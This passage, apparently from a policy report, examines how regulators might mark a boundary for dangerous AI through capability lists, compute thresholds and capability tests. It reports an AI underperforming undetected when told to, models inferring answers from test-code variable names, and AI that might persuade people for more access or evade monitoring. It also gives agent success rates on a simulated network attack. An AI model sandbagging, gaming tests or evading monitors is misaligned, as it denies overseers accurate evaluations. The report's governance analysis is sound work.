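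Experts also disagree about what each ability consists of. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" appears in many lists of dangerous abilities, but researchers dispute whether a system needs to copy itself to pose that danger. This matters for lawmakers because self-copying is one of the most common examples of a precursor trait.

The last question is at what level an ability becomes critical. Anthropic's threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's was that AI had substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates. These thresholds measure different things, and neither company derived its threshold from the risk of losing control. Stix and colleagues add that abilities may combine, and that nobody knows how to account for a system that partly has several of them.

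The evidence behind any list is also thin. Stix and colleagues found 40 scenarios of loss of control in the literature, but only 12 were concrete enough to rate for severity. Eight of those describe disasters that people could eventually contain, which leaves four concrete scenarios of permanent, worldwide disaster from which to work out what an existentially dangerous system needs.

They recommend regulating a system's surroundings instead, including its deployment context (what the system is for, and where), its affordances (the tools and resources it can reach) and its permissions (what it may do with them). For instance, an AI might have access to a social media site to read posts, but no permission to publish. Each system should get only the minimum it needs for its task. Critical infrastructure, the military and AI research count as high-stakes contexts that need extra care. Some uses,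 such as direct control of nuclear weapons, are unacceptable whatever the benefits.

Inspectors could use much of this now, because they can read a list of permissions without any theory of catastrophe, and *The Missing Boundary* suggests that permissions are the right thing to check. But the proposal governs how people use a system, not which systems they may build. A thief who stole Heron's weights would set his own permissions. Stix and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. The restrictions make AI less useful, so companies and governments will want to relax them, and a much more capable AI might persuade people to grant it more access or find its own way around the barriers. The approach is therefore weakest for the systems that a ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent.

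### Working backwards from a catastrophe

The *Playbook* appeared in November 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still finds no agreement among experts on which combination or level of capabilities loss of control would require. But researchers have continued to map how loss of control might happen and to ask what an AI would need at each stage.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. In some of its scenarios, an operator doesn't use the off switch or uses it for the wrong length of time. The paper traces each failure to causes that include traits of the AI, such as an accurate understanding of the people supervising it. That trait is a plausible precursor, but the operator's mistaken beliefs about the AI also contribute to these accidents, and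 testing the model would not reveal those beliefs.

*Signals in the Noise* (June 2026) describes a pathway that requires abilities AI systems had not yet fully demonstrated. But it notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could reportedly find unknown software vulnerabilities without human steering, which is directly relevant to one part of that pathway. The required abilities can evidently arrive one at a time, which is the best reason to watch for them.

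Precursors are hard to define because different pathways to danger require different capabilities. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found that every pathway they examined required the ability to write and modify code. Only the most severe pathways, which involved help with biological weapons, also required sophisticated pursuit of goals and coordination with outside people or systems. Restricting every AI able to write code would therefore address all of these pathways, but it would cover nearly every AI assistant on the market. If a rule restricted only systems capable of outside coordination, it would cover fewer harmless systems but miss the other pathways.

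Some pathways to catastrophe require very little from the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists conditions for a catastrophe that an AI causes on its own, including capability, autonomy, access, persistence and weak safeguards. According to the paper, these conditions don't apply to every pathway and aren't sufficient for disaster. People could do severe harm with a system that has hardly any autonomy, or they could hand over one decision after another until they could no longer realistically take back control.

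Component abilities pose a general problem because developers want many of them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, discuss deception, situational awareness, power seeking, autonomous replication and agency, and say there are many more. They point out that the same progress that makes a model better at programming might enable it to write code to copy itself. A company can't easily leave out a precursor ability that comes with an ability its customers are paying for.

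### Can one score combine them?

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the *Playbook*'s pessimism. It divides the risk into three factors: a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. It splits these into 13 measurable aspects, such as self-preservation, hacking and deception, and tests them with 29 tasks. It then multiplies the three factor scores together, on the theory that a system is dangerous only if it has all three. A model that scores 0.9 for motive, 0.9 for capability and 0.1 for evasion gets 0.081. One that scores 0.5 on each gets 0.125, so it ranks as riskier even though none of its scores is high.

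To check the score, they put 13 models through 400 simulated cases in contained environments. They counted a failure only if the model completed a harmful objective and a separate AI monitor didn't notice. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Capability alone did not explain the results, since GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely even though it and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable.

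This is progress on the problem of how abilities combine, but the result calls for caution. The study covered 13 models, several of them from one family, so the true correlation could easily be as low as 0.55. When Huang and colleagues predicted how a given model would do in a given scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57. They also built each scenario from one aspect of each factor, so the score and the outcome partly measure the same thing. In at least one scenario, they instructed the model to hide malicious software, so the failure looks more like obedience than an attempt to escape human control.

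The score could help a regulator with limited staff choose which models to examine first. But the regulator can't yet use it to decide where to stop, because nobody knows what score an existentially dangerous system would get.

### Tripwires, and what became of them

Karnofsky argued in 2024 that governments and companies should list dangerous abilities without waiting for agreement. He called them tripwires, another name for capability thresholds. Companies weren't waiting for a consensus before they built larger models, he reasoned, so they shouldn't wait for one before committing to precautions. (He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic.)

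He sketched six tripwires:

- advising a non-expert on how to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state develop far more damaging weapons of this kind
- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective
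- automating AI research, or dramatically accelerating it

Most of these describe harm that people could do with a model. Only the last is mainly about dangerous successors, and Karnofsky left planning, coordination and evasion of oversight for later work.

To qualify, an ability had to be part of a plausible threat, likely to emerge fairly soon, and hard to guard against. It also had to carry some real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Its description had to be clear enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could run in practice. For biological weapons, this test might check whether an AI can talk an amateur through a safe laboratory task of similar difficulty. If a model passed, the company should assume the model has the dangerous ability, since no harder test would be available to show otherwise.

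Karnofsky also partly answered the complaint that nobody can write a complete list. He left out some abilities because another ability on the list would probably give earlier warning. For example, he expected AI to become good at AI research before other kinds of research, because developers are especially likely to train for it and experiments give quick results. A short list could therefore be good enough if whoever writes it correctly guesses which abilities will arrive first.

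Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) says its policy pushed it to build better filters, switched on in May 2025, that are meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. But when Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, led a rewrite of the policy in February 2026, the company said that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

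Biology was its main example. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, much like the tests Karnofsky had in mind, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

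Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some hard commitments with public goals that the company will grade itself on, along with a risk report every three to six months. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

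Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards despite the ambiguity, as a cautious criterion should require. It considered the cost reasonable because it could still sell the model with the safeguards in place. A ban on precursors would require a company to give up the model on the same uncertain evidence, and Anthropic found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for getting anyone else to act.

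## Can training compute mark the boundary?

Anthropic ran careful tests and still couldn't tell what the results meant. Training compute avoids that problem because it is a count of arithmetic operations. A company can estimate it before training starts, and anyone with the same figures will get roughly the same answer. If AI became dangerous at some known number of operations, lawmakers could write that number into law and have inspectors count chips to enforce it.

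### Counting the operations

A language model learns from text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, essentially its weights) to produce a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. That gives a rule of thumb:

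training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An inspector who doesn't know the model's size can estimate the training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of that speed would finish training the example model in about 18 days.

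The formula should count only the parameters a model uses on each token, which in many models is only part of the total. It also suits pre-training better than reinforcement learning, in which the model uses extra operations to write its own practice answers. Companies don't necessarily disclose or even track their exact compute, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). Chips can also work with less precise numbers, and it's unclear whether a less precise operation should count as a whole one. In MIRI's proposed agreement, Scher and colleagues use whichever count is higher, so that a company can't get under the limit by changing its number format.

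### Where the lines are now

The example model is below the thresholds in EU and Californian law, and more than six times over the limit that MIRI wants.

| Rule or proposal | Line (FLOP) | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
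| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Published safety information and incident reports | Took effect in January 2026 |
| MIRI's agreement | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| MIRI's agreement, further training of existing models | 10²³ | Prohibition | Proposal |
| MIRI's agreement, any training run | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | Proposal |

Under Article 51 of the European Union's *AI Act*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Office began enforcing the resulting duties on 2 August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Makers of the most advanced models must now address risks including loss of human control.

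The 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the European Commission hadn't committed to an update. The Commission had listed a review for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In July, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk systems, ban some uses and cut paperwork. In September, Ansari (2026) still listed the threshold as in force in *Beyond Training*.

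Bans based on training compute exist only as proposals, and neither the EU nor California has adopted one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements, four of which give numbers. Their outright bans start at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷. Another plan, described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ until adequate safety mechanisms exist. The proposed thresholds therefore differ by up to a factor of a thousand, a much wider gap than in the dispute over the IAEA's plutonium figure, which critics wanted to divide by about eight.

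MIRI's plan is the most detailed of these. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report its training code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At top speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so secretly breaking the training ban with unmonitored chips would be very slow.

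### Why compute appeals to regulators

Compute's main advantage is that a limit on it can apply before a model is trained. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. By then someone may have stolen the weights. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, so they settle for limiting compute.

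Large training runs also need scarce physical equipment. By Belfield's count, each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimated that about three factories make the main processors for all the world's AI chips. He added that a data centre with 50,000 H100s is hard to hide because each chip uses about as much electricity as an average home.

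*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as a pragmatic but indirect proxy, partly because tests for dangerous abilities can't address failures that nobody has foreseen. A compute limit can be applied without first listing the dangers. A system's classification under the limit also doesn't change when its surroundings do. If a DNA company stopped screening its orders, Heron could become more dangerous, but the number of operations used to train it would stay the same.

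Belfield's case assumes that companies will keep needing enormous amounts of compute to build the best models. He says the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

### A low limit, because nobody knows the right one

Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, and MIRI doesn't claim to have found the point where training becomes dangerous. The cap on unmonitored chips rose from eight H100s in the draft Scher presented in August 2025 to 16 in the published agreement.

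They treat this ignorance as a reason to set the limit low. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the sensible response is to brake well before the edge. Stopping too late would be especially hard to undo because a trained model is easy to copy and run. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a country trained a dangerous model and then deleted it, other countries would have no reliable way to confirm that every copy was gone, so they would have to monitor even small groups of chips from then on.

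This is a good argument for a low limit, but it would also support one lower than 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues in effect set the limit at a scale that people had already tried without disaster. They chose it because they expect models below 10²⁴ to be safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, and because it leaves some room for improvement.

Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and Scher said in August that, to his knowledge, nobody had trained a dangerous one. If he was right, a ban at that level would have produced dozens of false alarms. But some of those models may have been precursors, and the number of operations used to train them could not show whether they were. MIRI accepts the false alarms because it considers missing a dangerous system much worse. Its proposal cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval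 powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below current practice.

### How the line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute by improving algorithms and data. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the standard historical estimate is that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It implies that compute efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to three.

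If training efficiency triples every year, it improves 27-fold in three years. A 10²⁴ FLOP run would then produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. To keep restricting the same models, the regulator would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

More recent estimates are mostly higher. In February 2026, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gave a best guess of about 10 times a year including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how much less training compute newer models needed to match older ones. For models from 2023 to 2025, it found progress of 16 to 60 times a year, depending on the method, and it forecast about 20 times for the following year. At the low end, Gundlach's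 *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10²⁴ run matches after three years, in today's FLOP | Limit needed to hold today's line |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 10 times | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ |
| 20 times | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

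If the gains were tenfold a year, the ban would have to fall below the level at which MIRI now wants monitoring to begin. Small clusters would also become a problem. Sixteen H100s, which nobody would be monitoring, perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in a year at half speed, a quarter of MIRI's limit. After 15 months of threefold annual gains, or seven months of tenfold annual gains, that would be enough to match a run that takes 10²⁴ operations today.

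All of these rates are uncertain. Companies often don't publish their training compute, and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to show long trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and estimated rates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, using a method it calls "quite unreliable". Epoch AI reports a criticism that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of its author's own estimates.

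Some evidence suggests that a cap on training would itself slow the drift. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. A decade of progress might have raised efficiency only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the whole field. Most of the gain came from switching to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and from better balancing model size and data, both of which help more in larger runs. Developers who had to keep their runs small would therefore benefit less from new methods. But Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and that the results extrapolate by five orders of magnitude. It adds that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

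Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who lowered the limit on a yearly schedule would have little warning of another such jump. This is why MIRI's agreement also restricts research into better algorithms.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany instead want a higher threshold, to spare local companies. Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to pick out the few largest projects. The compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the biggest runs have probably passed 10²⁶. A threshold that kept up with them would rise from 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁷ in three years. But if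 the danger depends on what a model can do, and not on how it ranks among its rivals, the threshold has to track a fixed level of ability, and so it has to fall. With threefold yearly efficiency gains, it would drop to 3.7 × 10²³ over the same period, more than 3,000 times lower than the threshold that follows the largest models. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", which could justify moving it either way.

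### What the count leaves out

Efficiency gains shift the whole relationship between compute and ability. Developers can also make a particular model more capable than its training compute suggests.

Reinforcement learning is the easiest of these methods to regulate, since a law can count its compute toward the total, as SB 53 and MIRI's agreement both do. But a given amount of compute may improve a model more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, improved performance on some benchmarks as much as the transformer did. A limit calibrated on pre-training would be too loose for models like these.

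Longer running time is harder to regulate because it adds nothing to the training count. A user can let a model think for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses these methods. He found that the EU threshold and the revoked American order both left out compute at the time of use. Barnett partly defends training limits, arguing that if a model needs a great deal of compute to become dangerous, it may be able to do so only on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

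*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a score that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and running compute. This would track ability better than training compute alone, but before anyone had used a model, an inspector would have to know how long it will run. The developer could promise a maximum for its own service, but not for weights it has published.

Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. If that ratio held for today's models, a company could use a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a nearly equal one with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under MIRI's limit. DistilBERT was a small language model from 2019, so the ratio may not carry over. Still, a rule that counts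 only the smaller model's training would miss most of the compute behind its abilities. Lawmakers could count the larger model's compute too, but they would then need to know which models had supplied the training data.

Fine-tuning an existing model takes even less compute, typically less than 1% of the amount used to train it originally, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ is meant for fine-tuning, because people already have the weights of many large models and no treaty could take them back.

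### How well compute predicts danger

Training compute is a good guide to general ability when differences in compute are very large. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 is clearly more capable. Compute is a poor guide over smaller differences or longer periods. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Ansari concludes that the claim "training compute determines capability" is false for the most advanced models.

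These comparisons all concern general ability, and dangerous abilities may correlate even less closely with compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that a model specialising in one field can outperform a larger general model there. A modest training run on virology data could therefore produce a more dangerous model than a huge run on ordinary text. An inspector also can't infer a model's motives from the amount of compute used to train it.

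*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Sara Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds, who calls hard-coded limits "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Defenders usually reply that compute should only select which models get a closer look. Belfield describes it as a trigger for extra scrutiny, and Ansari as a useful but insufficient first screen. Most of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that it shouldn't be used alone. The EU's presumption works roughly this way. According to Bertuzzi, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, and others want to revise the threshold and give companies a way to rebut the presumption.

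This reply deals well with false alarms, because a later test can clear a large but harmless model. It helps less with misses, because nobody will examine a small but dangerous model that falls below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of these dangerous models but create more paperwork, which is a reasonable tradeoff when crossing the threshold leads only to a test.

It also assumes that regulators can safely wait for the test. MIRI wants to prevent dangerous models from existing at all, and no one can examine a model before its developer has trained it. A ban that applies before training has to rely on compute and whatever else inspectors can learn from the developer's plan. Whether compute is good enough therefore depends largely on whether a trained model is already too dangerous before its release.

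### What a compute line can separate

At a given date and with known methods, a compute threshold separates projects that only a few companies can afford from everything else. Inspectors can use it to decide which data centres to visit, and most software developers can be sure that the rule doesn't concern them.

Training compute can't separate an existentially dangerous system from a precursor, because the difference between them may come from tools, running time or a few weeks of extra training. A compute threshold would also identify only some precursors. A huge model fresh from pre-training would exceed it, but a narrow program that invents better training methods could be far below it.

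MIRI's agreement doesn't try to separate existentially dangerous systems from precursors. Barnett uses "catastrophically dangerous" for systems that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build such a system, or be modified to do either. The 10²⁴ limit is supposed to lie below them all. He says such a limit can work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and every model below the limit remains harmless. Training spread across many small clusters would break the first condition, and efficiency gains weaken both.

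If the limit on training compute is low, regulators don't have to find the boundary, but they still have to notice when it drops closer to the limit. Under the agreement, inspectors would test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and use the results to decide when to lower the limits, so even a ban based on compute would depend on measuring what models can do.

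## Can capability tests mark the boundary?

Capability tests avoid the main weakness of counting compute because they measure the abilities people worry about, not the compute used to build the model. Frontier AI companies already describe dangerous abilities in their safety frameworks and test new models for them before release. A law could use the same method, so it matters how companies decide whether a particular model meets a written threshold.

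### One threshold, step by step

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers risks including biological and chemical weapons. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how OpenAI applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra, which the company released on 3 September 2026.

OpenAI starts with a threat scenario in which a novice tries to make a known weapon. Under its framework, a model reaches the High level if it can give such a person meaningful help. The company can't check this by asking novices to make weapons. It reasons that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of their main obstacles, so it gives the model four sets of questions about laboratory work. For each set, it picks a warning score based on how well experts did.

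| Questions about | Warning score | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments that went wrong | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse some of these questions. The last column counts those refusals as correct, so it is an upper bound on how many Astra could answer correctly. In the third row, counting refusals as correct moves Astra from well under the warning score to well over it. Because three of the four results were above the warning score, OpenAI treated Astra as High "precautionarily", and added that laboratory studies with people might later change that conclusion. The High level requires safeguards, so Astra refuses dangerous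 requests, other software blocks them, and OpenAI bans users who persist.

The weakest step is the one from an ability to a test that measures it. The virology experts who set the standard in the first row averaged 22.1%, though they are presumably competent in the laboratory. A model that scores 56% clearly knows a lot of virology, but the score doesn't measure how far a novice would get with its help.

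OpenAI also has a higher level, Critical, for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. It tested Astra for this level with four prediction problems, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. OpenAI found it difficult to set warning scores for three of the problems and based those scores partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the warning score on all four problems.

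### How the companies' thresholds differ

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It used Anthropic's February 2026 policy, but the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July still has no cyber threshold. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but in September it judged Astra by the existing levels.

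| Company | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No threshold | 1. Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. 2. Can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad instruction | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes all the engineering without people |
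| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | General definition for misuse: gives someone significantly more power to cause severe harm than existing tools do |

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on harm in the world, so a model might cross it because defenders had stopped patching their software. The ban on AI that could cause extinction has the same difficulty. OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, but point out that a model could reach High without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. Neither of the other companies has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks.

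Anthropic and OpenAI have upper biological thresholds that look similar, but they test for different things. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, and asks whether the model could replace the specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit from perhaps a few hundred people in the world. OpenAI asks whether the model gives an expert enough help. A model that made experts much faster without replacing any of them could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

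### Two models and one simulated attack

In April 2026 two new models did something no earlier model had done. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated corporate network in which an AI agent must complete 32 steps to carry out a full attack. Anterola and colleagues collected the results for successive models. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o, whose average comes from runs with 10 million.

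| Model | Release | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The Institute first reported 3 complete attacks in 10 for Mythos Preview, and the figure of 6 comes from a later evaluation.

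OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.5, but the model's two successes can't have first triggered them. OpenAI had already deployed a model it treated as High in February, when no model had finished the attack. Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross. Its earlier policy had described dangerous cyber abilities but left the threshold and the safeguards undecided, and the February rewrite dropped the cyber category.

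Anthropic nevertheless decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a reader's notes on the model's system card, this was a separate judgement about cyber risk that the policy did not require. Mythos Preview therefore stayed restricted although no formal threshold applied to it, while the model that went on sale had fewer successes but was subject to one.

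In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave cyberattacks out of a policy about catastrophes, though he understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own. The omission is harder to defend in a rule about existential danger, because an AI that had escaped human control would probably need to break into computers whatever else it planned to do.

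Based on these results, Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed attacks at a rate distinguishable from zero, with the token budget and surrounding software fixed in advance. They prefer this to a threshold such as 5% because a company would find it harder to dispute. Outsiders could run the test today, though no regulator yet has the power to enforce the result. This would be the lowest of several thresholds, with higher ones for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into hardened targets without human help.

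### What ten failures prove

Suppose the inspector runs Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, through the simulated attack ten times, and it fails every time. This result is far from proof that Heron can't do it.

If Heron completes an attack with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. That chance is about 35% if p is 10%, about 11% if p is 20%, and just under 5% if p is 26%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%, and the inspector can't rule out that Heron would complete one attack in five.

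Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 as below 5% on the strength of ten failures. That is too confident, since proving it would take 59 failures in a row. The number of runs grows quickly from there:

| To show that the true rate is below | Runs needed, all of them failures |
|---|---|
| 26% | 10 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Low success rates matter because attackers can try again. A model with a 5% success rate would pass the ten-run test, with no successes, about 60% of the time. An attacker who ran the model 60 times against similar targets would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

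By contrast, if Heron completes the attack once, without cheating or using leaked answers, then it can complete the attack under those conditions. Tests therefore show the presence of an ability much better than its absence. But a few successes give only a rough idea of how capable a model is. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, but the difference could be luck. If two equally capable models had eight successes between them in ten runs each, the split would be at least this uneven about 17% of the time.

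The proposed common threshold has the same problem. Anterola and colleagues didn't want it to depend on a single lucky run, so they require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. But with their method, one success in ten runs already puts the lower end at about 0.25%, so a single run can still decide the outcome.

### Getting a model to do its best

Running a test more times helps only if each run draws out what the model can do. Otherwise the model looks safer than it is. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It thought this was unlikely to have hidden much, but it had missed these techniques despite being one of the few companies with a written policy on the subject.

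Test results also depend on the token budget. In the simulated attack, raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never succeeds with 100 million tokens might succeed with a billion. The proposed common threshold fixes the budget so that different laboratories get comparable results, but an attacker with more money can exceed it. For this reason, OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

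A regulator could allow for this by restricting models well before they reached the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy took this approach, requiring a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, measured by how far a developer had scaled up the model. In October 2024 the company dropped the requirement because it could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be.

A model might also recognise a test and hold back. OpenAI found that when its researchers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without their monitors noticing. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment isn't evidence that it underperforms by choice, but it does mean that the monitors can't guarantee that a low score reflects a model's real ability. If Heron were holding back, the inspector could run it 299 times and learn no more than she had from the first ten runs.

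Some errors instead make a model look more capable than it is. In one test of attacks on a web browser's software, OpenAI gave Astra a particular flaw to exploit. Astra failed to exploit it but got in through another published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI suspects that such recall inflated the score. In a biology test that the company has since retired, some unfinished versions of the model inferred from the name of a variable in the test software how many correct answers to expect. Errors like these could produce false alarms. An inspector can often catch them by reading what the model did, but she can't use that record to find an ability the model never showed.

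### When models outgrow the tests

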